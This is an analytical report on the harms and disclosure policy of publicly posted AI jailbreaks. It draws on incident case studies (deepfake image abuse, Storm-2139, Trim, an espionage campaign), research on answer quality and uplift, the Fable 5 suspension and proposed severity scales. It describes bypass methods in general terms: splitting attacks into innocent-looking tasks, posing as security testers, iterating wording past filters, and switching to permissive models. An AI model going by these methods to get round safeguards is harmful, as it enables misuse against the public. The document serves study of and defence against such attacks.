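The second term isn't zero. A privately reported jailbreak keeps working until the developer fixes it, and other people may find it in the meantime. A developer under no public pressure may also take longer. The difference could even be negative, if a post speeds up the fix so much that it prevents more misuse than it invites. (This leaves out other costs, such as the disruption to ordinary users when Fable 5 went offline.)

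A post leads to harm when someone obtains the technique, it still works when they try it, the model's answer gives them uplift, and they act on it. Uplift means the answer lets them do something they couldn't have done as easily with tools already available. The expected number of incidents is the number of people who see the post multiplied by the probability of each of these four steps, given the steps before it.

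Suppose 50,000 people see a prompt, and one in 1,000 of them copies it with harmful intentions. Half of those people use it before the developer fixes it, a tenth of that half get an answer they couldn't have found elsewhere, and a fifth of those who get one go through with their plan. The result is one incident for every two posts. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a large audience can lead to incidents even if many people drop out at every step. An error of a factor of ten in any one of the probabilities would change the result by the same factor, so no one can conclude much without knowing them.

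The table grades the main incidents by these four links.

| Case | Used a posted technique? | Did it still work? | Did it give uplift? | Did someone act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of Taylor Swift, January 2024 | Probably | Yes | Some | Yes |
| Storm-2139, image abuse on Microsoft's servers, 2024 | Yes, a public tool that ran on stolen keys | Yes | Yes, for unskilled users | Yes, Microsoft alleges |
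| Fraud with a jailbroken Gemini, from September 2025 | Unknown | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 | No sign of one | Not applicable | Yes | Yes |
| "Trim", a hacking tool built on Claude, 2026 | Mostly Trim's own methods | Yes, Trim claims | Unclear | No known victims |

### Sexual images made with Microsoft's tools

In late January 2024, AI-made sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. One post reportedly drew 45 million views before it came down (Popular Science, *AI-generated Taylor Swift porn deepfakes ran rampant on X*). Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, traced the images to 4chan, where users had made a game of getting commercial image generators to produce lewd and sometimes violent pictures of famous women. CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* lists OpenAI's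 DALL-E and two Microsoft products, Designer and Bing Image Creator, among the targets. For weeks, users had competed daily to find words and phrases that would get past the filters, according to Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024).

4chan was one source of the images, but Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* cites reporting by the technology site 404 Media that they had spread to X from a Telegram group that was devoted to abusive pictures of women and whose members used a free Microsoft tool.

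Fake pornography is the best-documented case of harm from openly shared bypasses. People shared wording that worked and used it to make the images. How much the bypasses added is less certain, because people had been making fake pornography with software for years, but a free website that needs no technical skill lets many more people do it. The last two steps from bypass to harm are also unusually short, because the image itself is the harm. Someone with a fake nude only has to post it, while someone with a recipe for a chemical weapon still has to find the ingredients and make it.

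The evidence doesn't show which phrase, or even which product, produced the viral pictures. OpenAI told CBS News that they hadn't come from ChatGPT or the company's API, and Microsoft was still investigating.

The effect private reporting would have had is also unclear. The people in the 4chan thread wanted the pictures and would not have reported the bypasses to Microsoft. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* describes Microsoft adding protections to Designer after the site's reporting, roughly a week after the images went viral. A bystander who read the thread and reported it when the competitions began might have got the same changes made weeks earlier. The case is a good argument for reporting channels that accept tips from onlookers, but a weaker one against jailbreakers who post their own discoveries, because the people who shared these bypasses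 were the ones abusing them.

In a later report, Graphika noted that participants in the daily challenges had shared their best jailbreaking methods. It also found 4chan users making fake sexual images of female athletes. The abuse therefore continued after Microsoft's changes, although the later images may not have come from jailbroken tools.

### Storm-2139

A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 was more organised. In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed somebody using its customers' API keys, the passwords that let software use a paid service, to generate prohibited images. It sued ten unidentified people that December and named four of them in February 2025. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators who built the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them (often for payment), and users who made the images.

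The details come from Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), so they are allegations rather than court findings. The defendants allegedly published a program on a public web page for anyone to download. It sent image requests to Microsoft's servers using stolen keys, tried to stop the service from rewriting a user's prompt into something safer, and reported when the content filter had rejected a prompt. Even people with little skill could therefore keep adjusting their wording until a prompt got through, without writing any code. The defendants allegedly generated thousands of harmful images.

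This case appears to satisfy all four links. It also shows why a tool is more dangerous than a prompt, since its creators solved the technical problems once and everyone else could use the result. But the operation depended heavily on stolen keys. A private report about the filters would have left the keys in the group's hands, and a published prompt without any keys would have given users much less. Microsoft disrupted the operation by getting a court order to seize the group's website, but seizing a website would not stop the use of a prompt that thousands of people had already copied.

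The complaint also gives rare evidence of what users did once they had access. Of the seven users it describes, four made abusive images of celebrities, while the other three gained access unlawfully but did not appear to make anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. These seven are only the users investigators happened to identify, so they can't support an estimate of how often access leads to harm. Even among users of a criminal service, however, access did not always lead to the harm the safeguards were meant to prevent.

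Microsoft left the prompts and images out of its court filings to keep them from circulating further. It described the abuse in enough detail for a judge and the public without revealing a working method, which is roughly what critics ask jailbreakers to do.

### Jailbreaks for sale

Criminals also sell access to jailbroken models. The security company Cato Networks reported in 2025 that one chatbot marketed to criminals as "WormGPT" was xAI's Grok with standing instructions to ignore its safeguards. Sellers also advertise the jailbreaks themselves. In June 2026 ZeroFox, a company that monitors criminal channels, found offers on Telegram for jailbreaks of Claude 4.6 and Opus 4.8. One seller claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model.

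These offers show that a market exists, but not that the products work, since people who sell jailbreaks to criminals can easily cheat their buyers. They are also ambiguous evidence about public posting. Buyers have little reason to pay for a prompt they could copy from GitHub, so an active market suggests that free jailbreaks don't work well or that buyers don't know where to find them. Sellers may equally be repackaging free prompts for people who don't want to search. ZeroFox found no Telegram offers of a jailbreak for Fable 5 or its sibling Mythos 5, which is some evidence that Pliny's announcement that month had not given sellers anything they could use.

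At least one criminal seems to have found a jailbroken model useful. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a Russian-speaking man who ran a political Telegram channel for American readers, with about 17,000 subscribers. From September 2025, as part of a cryptocurrency fraud, he used a jailbroken Gemini to write posts, set up servers, guess victims' passwords and run a chatbot in the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory. This is good evidence for the last three links. Where he got the jailbreak is not established, so it is unclear whether the case counts against public posting.

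### Trim

The case of "Trim", a Russian-speaking hacker, looks most like a path from a public post to a criminal product. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) reports that Trim joined a Russian-language crime forum on 13 March 2026 and posted six methods for getting Claude Opus to write malware. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) dates the post to 31 March. Trim wasn't selling anything yet and said the aim was to earn the forum's trust. Another member replied with technical details and confirmed that the methods worked.

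On 21 June, Trim returned with a program that scans websites for security holes. It combined Claude Opus 4.8 and a Chinese model, GLM-5, with fourteen ordinary scanning tools. Trim said it could report on a target in less than ten minutes. Trim gave the first fifty testers free access and invited partners to help make money from the program.

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Maor's claim that this is a blueprint for the criminal underground. Trim's claims about how well the methods and the product work come from advertisements, and Maor doesn't identify any victims. The conventional scanners would find many security holes without Claude, so it's unclear how much Claude adds. Trim also advised readers to switch to other models whenever Claude refused, including one they could run without any restrictions on a rented server. This advice supports Pliny's argument that a determined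 attacker who loses one jailbreak will switch to another model.

The tool may be connected to a public post. Trim said that the tool's instructions to Opus 4.8 came from a leaked system prompt for Fable 5, and Pliny had posted what was supposedly that prompt shortly after the model's launch on 9 June. Trim could have copied it from Pliny, but there were other possible sources, since Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts itself. Maor describes the system prompt as the main source of the rules on what Fable 5 must never do. If Anthropic is right that its separate classifiers matter more, the leak was much less useful to an attacker than Maor suggests. In any case, Trim was using the prompt with a different model.

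Trim made jailbreaking methods available to other criminals, so the first link holds for the forum's readers. But the comparison with a private report makes little sense, because nobody expects a malware seller to submit findings to Anthropic's bounty programme. A norm among hobbyists against immediate posting would not have influenced Trim either.

### Espionage and the newest threat reports

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign. By Anthropic's account, the operators got around the safeguards by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked innocent and by claiming to be security testers. Jailbreakers had discussed both ideas in public for years, so the operators may have learned from those discussions. But a state intelligence service would not need public posts to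 think of inventing a good reason for a request.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, says that a wide range of attackers have since adopted that campaign's methods. The attackers in its cyber, weapons and biology cases mostly got access through stolen keys, fake accounts and unauthorised resellers, then hid their purpose or divided the work among many sessions. A weapons team in Yemen did both to get help with rocket guidance software. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the team's requests but not all, and the team later test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

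Someone who controls the whole conversation can do this without a clever prompt. It also gives developers a different problem from the one launch-day posts create, because no single request looks bad enough to block.

The report does contain a good example of attackers doing damage with powerful tools that were published openly, but the tools were software, not jailbreaks. Several of the groups used free frameworks that direct AI agents through the stages of a cyberattack. One of them, a French-speaking hacktivist working alone, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist targeted 42 organisations, mainly connected with European politics, broke into at least 14, and took about 140,000 records from one of them, including people's political opinions. Security professionals use such frameworks for legitimate testing, so the case for publishing them is stronger than the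 case for publishing a jailbreak for malware.

Only one of the misuse cases involved Fable 5 or a Mythos-class model, and in that case somebody was copying a model's abilities. This is the best available evidence that Pliny's post about Fable 5 did little harm. However, Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and Fable 5 was available for only part of the period.

Google and OpenAI have also published threat reports, though the ones considered here are older. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that attackers in late 2025 were increasingly using AI for reconnaissance, deceptive messages and malware, and becoming more productive as a result. OpenAI (2025) banned accounts apparently linked to Russian-speaking criminals who were developing password stealers and remote-control malware, and who posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel. Both reports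 are evidence that criminals find commercial models useful, but neither establishes that a publicly posted jailbreak enabled the misuse.

Threat reports are a poor source of evidence on ordinary copying of posted jailbreaks. Anthropic says it picked its cases because they were novel or notable, and that they are not typical. The case of a teenager who pastes a prompt from Discord to write a phishing email would be neither novel nor notable, even if thousands of others were doing the same.

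### Whether a jailbroken model gives good answers

A jailbreak that works may still produce poor answers. This is difficult to test directly, since few people are qualified to judge bomb-making instructions, and fewer have an unrestricted version of the same model to compare them with. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round the problem by making models refuse harmless questions that have known answers. They instructed or trained versions of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, to decline questions about mathematics or biology, then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and marked the results. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

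jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

The second accuracy figure counts only the questions the jailbroken model answered, so the tax measures the quality of answers separately from how often the jailbreak works.

The tax was as high as 92%. In one test, the middle-sized Llama model originally got about 94% of school mathematics problems right. Under a jailbreak in which another AI system keeps rewriting the request, using devices such as role-play and emotional appeals, it got only about 8% right, a tax of 91%. An attacker who relied on those answers would usually be wrong, and might not know it.

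Other jailbreaks barely reduced the quality of the model's answers. Showing the model a long series of examples in which it answers forbidden questions largely preserved its accuracy, although this jailbreak worked less than 20% of the time in one biology test. How often a jailbreak worked had no clear relation to how much it damaged the answers. The damage was not smaller in larger models, nor was it consistently greater on harder problems.

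The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku with its real safeguards by rewriting mathematics problems to look like questions about bombs or drug trafficking. The most successful jailbreaks got an answer more than 99% of the time, and accuracy fell by at most 26%. That loss is much smaller than the worst one for Llama and probably wouldn't discourage an attacker.

Nikolić and colleagues tested jailbreak methods from academic papers on models that are now old, so their figures don't apply directly to what people post on X today. The method that most reduced the models' abilities resembles what many hobbyists do by hand, which suggests that some frightening screenshots contain bad advice. But public posting may weaken this protection, because many people trying the same prompts and comparing results can pick out the ones that leave the model's abilities intact. A lone attacker would find this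 harder.

### The biology trial

Even a correct answer may not help a person who can't put it into practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and randomly assigned half to use the internet without AI and half to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

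The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial comes close to showing what happens when novices have a jailbreak that always defeats the classifiers and doesn't make the model less capable.

Access to AI made no detectable difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

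The other results were slightly more favourable to AI. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without it, though this could still be chance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that made up the work. The pooled estimate was that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

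So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Experts had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it only weakly supports the claim that the models gave no help.

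Hong and colleagues say their results should not serve as a worst-case estimate, and newer models are the main reason to take that caveat seriously. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled person with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models. A better model would make fewer of the errors that held participants back, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. It would not improve anyone's manual skill, though it might be better at identifying from a photograph what had gone wrong.

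The people most likely to benefit from a jailbreak may be working scientists rather than novices. Anthropic's five biology cases involve such scientists, whom it does not accuse of intending harm. One was planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Because the classifiers on stronger models blocked this kind of work, the scientist spent weeks using Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which in Anthropic's estimate gave only limited help. A universal jailbreak for a stronger model would have bypassed those classifiers. In this case, the value of a jailbreak is the extra help a stronger model can give compared with a weaker one, which grows every time a developer releases a better model.

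This argument also has a limit, because a jailbreak adds little if a permissive alternative is nearly as good. For example, one platform that served virologists automatically sent requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them.

The trial provides even less evidence about cyberattacks. A novice with a correct protocol for growing cells can still contaminate the dish, but a person with working malware only has to run it, and an AI agent may do that for them. On present evidence, the most worrying jailbreaks are those that let people carry out cyberattacks using a model much more capable than the free alternatives.

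### What software researchers measured

Data on the effects of disclosure are much better for ordinary software than for AI jailbreaks. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) used records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security products to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before public disclosure, 11 of which were not previously known to have been exploited that early. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

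These results support both sides of the disclosure debate. Attackers may exploit a flaw for months before the vendor hears of it, as Rauch argued, and publication can bring in many more attackers, as Culp warned. However, the study counted attacks rather than damage, and many of the later attacks may have hit computers that were already patched. It also didn't compare flaws published immediately with similar flaws reported privately, which is the comparison needed to judge whether immediate posting causes more harm.

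In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that once a flaw was public, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This supports Schneier's claim that publicity makes vendors hurry.

Publicly posting jailbreaks probably increases attacks in the short run too. A prompt is even easier to copy than an exploit, so its use should rise sharply when somebody posts it. But the rise should end sooner on a hosted model, because users don't have to install the fix.

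The effect of disclosure on software patching is harder to apply to AI jailbreaks. Public pressure helps with software because a vendor usually knows how to fix a bug once it decides to. It helps less when an AI developer can block a posted wording but not remove the weakness behind it. The GPT-3.5 prompts still worked after months in public, which is a reason not to assume that jailbreak posts speed up fixes by anything like two and a half times. Microsoft's quick changes to Designer suggest that publicity can speed up fixes, though they followed a bigger scandal than most posts could cause.

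### Absence of evidence

The fact that no one has traced a disaster to a posted jailbreak does not show that posting is safe. If one post in a hundred caused serious harm, investigators who followed up 300 posts would still have about a 5% chance of finding no serious harm. One in a hundred would be an alarming rate for something that people do every week. Nobody outside the developers has followed up anywhere near 300 posts.

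Anthropic searched its records after Pliny's announcement about Fable 5 and found nothing truly dangerous. This is evidence that harm did not occur, although Anthropic is an interested party. There is no comparable search for most posted jailbreaks, including those for models with weaker safeguards and less thorough monitoring, so the absence of known harm from them is weaker evidence.

Developers could repeat much of what Bilge and Dumitras did, though none appears to have done so. They could search their records for a posted prompt and close rewordings of it, and count how many accounts used it each day before and after the post. Use before the post would show how often other people had already found the same jailbreak. Developers could also measure how many attempts succeeded, what people asked for and how long the fix took, and compare the results with those for jailbreaks of similar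 severity that were reported privately. They could publish the totals without releasing any prompts or identifying any users.

They would need to do it quickly, because the records don't last. Microsoft told the court that its Azure service keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and that some approved customers can turn this storage off. The platform for virologists had an arrangement in which the provider kept no data, so nobody could read the requests afterwards.

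Even complete records would cover only the first three links. A developer can see that someone asked for a phishing email and received one, but usually can't see whether they sent it or anyone fell for it. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit in its work on propaganda campaigns, where it has to rely on public reporting and other companies' data once the material leaves Claude. To count victims, researchers would have to match developers' records with those of the police, banks and companies that were attacked.

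## How a government order and severity scores changed the cost of publishing

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department responded to a jailbreak without waiting for a count of victims. It issued an order that led the company to switch the model off for everyone. Until then, people who posted a working prompt mainly risked a warning or a closed account. Now they also had to consider that a jailbreak might make everyone, including them, lose access to the model.

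### The order and its reversal

The order covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released as two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
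| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its order, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The order was an export control, a legal restriction on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. The government had never used one to restrict an AI model before, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from CNAS, an American security think tank. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone.

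According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday and gave no details of the security concern. Brainstorm's *Fix this code* (2026) adds that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in countries including Russia and China might use the models.

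Most of the public information about the government's case is second-hand. CNAS reports that officials heard within days of the launch that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5 and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. The administration called its source a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS says the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable the model. Anthropic understood that the government had heard about a single, narrow jailbreak, and said officials had offered only verbal evidence.

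The government had reason to worry. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, so an official who heard that the safeguards had failed could fear that anyone might now be able to use those abilities. Whether that fear was justified depended on how much the jailbreak unlocked, which the two sides disputed.

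Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process. But it objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow jailbreak, and said that the same standard would essentially stop every leading developer from releasing new models. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof from the same month by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof supports Anthropic's objection, because a government that recalled models whenever somebody found a jailbreak would eventually have to recall all of them.

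Some people doubted that the order was about security at all. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, pointed to the administration's "hostility toward Anthropic" and its willingness to weaken other export controls. In an Axios report quoted by Willison, an unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the solution might simply be an "attitude fix", so that nobody felt dismissed. If this one anonymous source is right, how Anthropic responded to officials mattered as well as the jailbreak.

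When the controls were lifted, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" suggests he thought the decision to release the model was the government's.

### What the Amazon researchers found

Anthropic privately gave the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling software flaws, and asked for her opinion. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read it, so her description is the most detailed independent one.

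Fable 5 refused to review the researchers' samples of flawed code for security problems. The researchers then asked it to fix the code, which it did, and they turned its output into scripts that test the fixes. This took several manual steps.

Anthropic describes the last stage differently, saying that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a test of a fix often tries the attack and checks that it fails. The same script can demonstrate the attack on an unpatched computer. This makes it hard for a classifier to separate defensive requests from offensive ones.

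Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

Anthropic ran these tests itself, but they are good evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers little help. They are weaker evidence about the technique, because the researchers chose known flaws and officials had most reason to fear that Fable 5 would find unknown ones. Someone would have to try the same technique on harder code to see whether it could lead to such discoveries. Anthropic may have done so, but it doesn't describe such a test.

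Anthropic still trained the new classifier, which stops the technique almost entirely but raises more false alarms. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing institute, reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak was minor, programmers now have to work with a stricter filter mainly because of the political reaction to it.

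### The confusion with Pliny's post

Anthropic traces the order to the Amazon report. Pliny had announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 in the same week, which Anthropic disputed, and some commentators have confused the two events. No official statement appears to blame Pliny's post. 0DIN, a company that tests models against known jailbreaks, wrote about the suspension that "a single published jailbreak can move markets and governments", but the Amazon researchers' jailbreak was not public when the government acted on it.

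In July, people on social media claimed that a second Pliny jailbreak had taken Fable 5 offline again on 2 July. The claim is unconfirmed and fits poorly with other reports. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) described the model as available worldwide on 4 July and mentioned no new suspension.

Fable 5 went offline because of a report that researchers had kept out of public view, although the case is often used as a warning about publishing. The best-known public post about the model had no known effect on the government. Other jailbreaks did not cause a recall either. CNAS notes that Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5 reported a jailbreak by UK AISI, which testers found within hours for single questions and extended within days to longer agentic tasks. 0DIN says it already had 11 jailbreaks of its own. The private report came from a "highly credible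 trusted partner" and the public post from a hobbyist on X, and the government seems to have reacted to who brought the jailbreak and how they described it.

### Moussouris's criticism

Moussouris thought the order harmed defenders and did nothing to slow attackers. Defenders need a model that can find a bug, fix it and write a test to confirm the fix, which is what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Attackers could turn to foreign and open-weight models, which export controls can't restrict. She expected many of these models to match Fable 5 within months.

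Moussouris had seen export controls go wrong before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among countries to coordinate export rules, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it accidentally covered reporting software flaws and sharing information during an attack. She was part of the American group that spent years negotiating exemptions. The order against Fable 5 applied to Anthropic's models, not to people who report or publish jailbreaks, but a broader rule as badly worded as the Wassenaar controls could make it risky for a hobbyist to send a jailbreak to a developer in another country.

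CyberScoop reported that dozens of cybersecurity experts signed an open letter calling on the administration to "Free Fable". Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledges that her colleagues had not read the Amazon report. The letter is therefore weak evidence about how serious the jailbreak was, though it strongly suggests that defenders valued the model.

After Fable 5 returned, Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* complained that the new classifier was doing what the company had warned about. The classifier passes some coding and debugging requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, and most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. Luta Security also thinks every American developer is now under pressure to adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid becoming the next target.

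Neither Moussouris nor Anthropic says how many harmless requests the classifier blocks, so we don't know how much it slows defenders. Moussouris's company sells services for managing software flaws, which gives her a commercial interest in the subject, but she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, so criticising the department was a risk for her.

### How the severity scale works

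The dispute over the Amazon report was hard to settle partly because nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Fortune (2026) describes the plan as a common scoring system together with a shared playbook for responding. In early July Anthropic published an early draft for cybersecurity jailbreaks, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

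| Axis | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on only one flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
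| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain concerns skill in cybersecurity, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak that only an expert prompter can use may still produce output that would impress a professional hacker.

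Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). It intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding scores on such a scale works like multiplying risks, as adding one to an earthquake's magnitude multiplies the energy released.

Scoring stops at CJS-0 if a prompt gives attackers no new capability, because under a simple sum the prompt could still score points for being easy to use and widely known.

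Staff can then raise the level if they think the calculation understates the risk, but they can't lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak revealed a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, because it becomes more dangerous when combined with another finding, or because the developer has no near-term fix. This rule restrains a developer less than it appears to, since the same staff choose the four scores and could keep the level down by giving a low score for capability gain.

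### What publication adds to the score

Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to write working attacks on several kinds of software flaw. It scores 3 for capability gain, 2 for breadth and 2 for ease of weaponisation, and the full score for discoverability is 2. (These scores are invented, to make the arithmetic easier to follow.) If the finder reports it to the developer and keeps it confidential, the calculation is:

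3 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 7

If the same person posts the prompt on X, it becomes:

3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9

Posting the prompt changes only how many people can get it. Ease of weaponisation stays the same because Anthropic scores it assuming the attacker already has the technique. Posting raises the jailbreak by one severity level if the next level starts at 8, but not if it starts at 10, although the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in either case.

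A jailbreak that adds no capability is rated CJS-0, however many people know the prompt. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0.

The Log4Shell example also shows that a jailbreak's severity level can fall over time. Staff can't override the calculation to lower a score, but a later assessment may produce a lower one because it compares the jailbreak with better tools. Even a firm believer in open information could accept this as a reason to delay publication, since a prompt that would be dangerous on launch day may be nearly harmless once free models have caught up.

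The Amazon jailbreak would presumably have scored at or near zero, given what Anthropic found when it tested other models. That score would have put the only jailbreak known to have taken a model offline in the scale's lowest category. Anthropic would say this is why governments need a scale. A sceptic could reply that Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute and that it supports Anthropic's side.

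The draft could also reward someone for publishing a jailbreak after a private report goes unanswered. Posting it could raise its severity score and perhaps get a faster response, because Anthropic promises to start work on a response immediately for the most severe class of jailbreaks. Anthropic could remove this incentive by promising a reply within a fixed time at every severity level.

It is also unclear who counts as a "trusted reporter". A university researcher or an Amazon employee probably would qualify. An anonymous member of a Discord server might keep a secret just as well, but Anthropic would have no easy way to know that.

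### Rival scales and the question of who decides

CNAS proposes a different scale, also with four axes: how many kinds of requests the jailbreak works on, whether it works in long agentic tasks as well as single questions, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. The last axis, which CNAS calls "diffusion", runs from a single sophisticated team, through groups that share methods, to an openly published technique and finally an openly published prompt.

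The last two steps matter for jailbreakers. CNAS's scale gives a lower score to describing a method while keeping the prompt private than to posting the prompt. Anthropic's draft gives the full score to any technique that is already public, so a jailbreaker who withholds the wording would do better under CNAS's scale. That scale also fits the evidence better, because a newcomer usually can't rebuild a prompt from a general description.

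CNAS also suggests that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a standing process to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models, assess their severity and authorise public disclosure. Such a process would have given officials a better basis for judging the Amazon report. It would also let an intelligence agency decide when people could read about a flaw, and many of the hobbyists who distrust developers would probably distrust the agency more.

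Resilient Cyber, a newsletter on software security, compares Anthropic's draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS gave people a shared vocabulary, but many organisations misused it as a list of what to fix first. A score reflects how bad a flaw could be, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected system matters. The newsletter cites research finding that choosing flaws by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random, and says that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing its repair deadlines on the scores.

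Anthropic's discoverability axis has a similar weakness. It measures whether attackers can get a prompt, so a prompt that nobody has copied gets the same score as one that thousands of people are using. Developers could correct for this with their own usage records. The draft also leaves out what the model can do in a particular product. Jailbreaking a customer-service chatbot is much less serious than using the same prompt on an agent that can change a company's servers.

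The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that an independent body should own the scale, because people will doubt scores that developers give their own products. It suggests OWASP, a nonprofit that already has a draft scoring system for AI flaws in general. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that scoring project, so the recommendation isn't neutral, but the newsletter is right that Anthropic's scale has a conflict of interest.

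### The technique Pliny withheld

On 24 July 2026, about three weeks after Fable 5 returned, Pliny announced that they would withhold a technique they called universal, citing fear of "more model bans" as one reason. The decision was surprising because Pliny usually posts within hours of a launch and has argued that information should nearly always be free.

More than four months later, no developer or independent tester appears to have publicly confirmed the technique. There is also no public sign that Pliny has since released it, or of who received it, if anyone did. The claim that it was universal therefore rests on Pliny's word. Pliny could have settled this by letting an independent tester try the technique on a set of forbidden questions and publish only the success rate.

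Withholding a prompt is safer than posting it, but coordinated disclosure also requires giving the technique to the developer so the company can fix the flaw. If Pliny told nobody, the company learned only that a flaw might exist, and anyone else who found it could go on using it.

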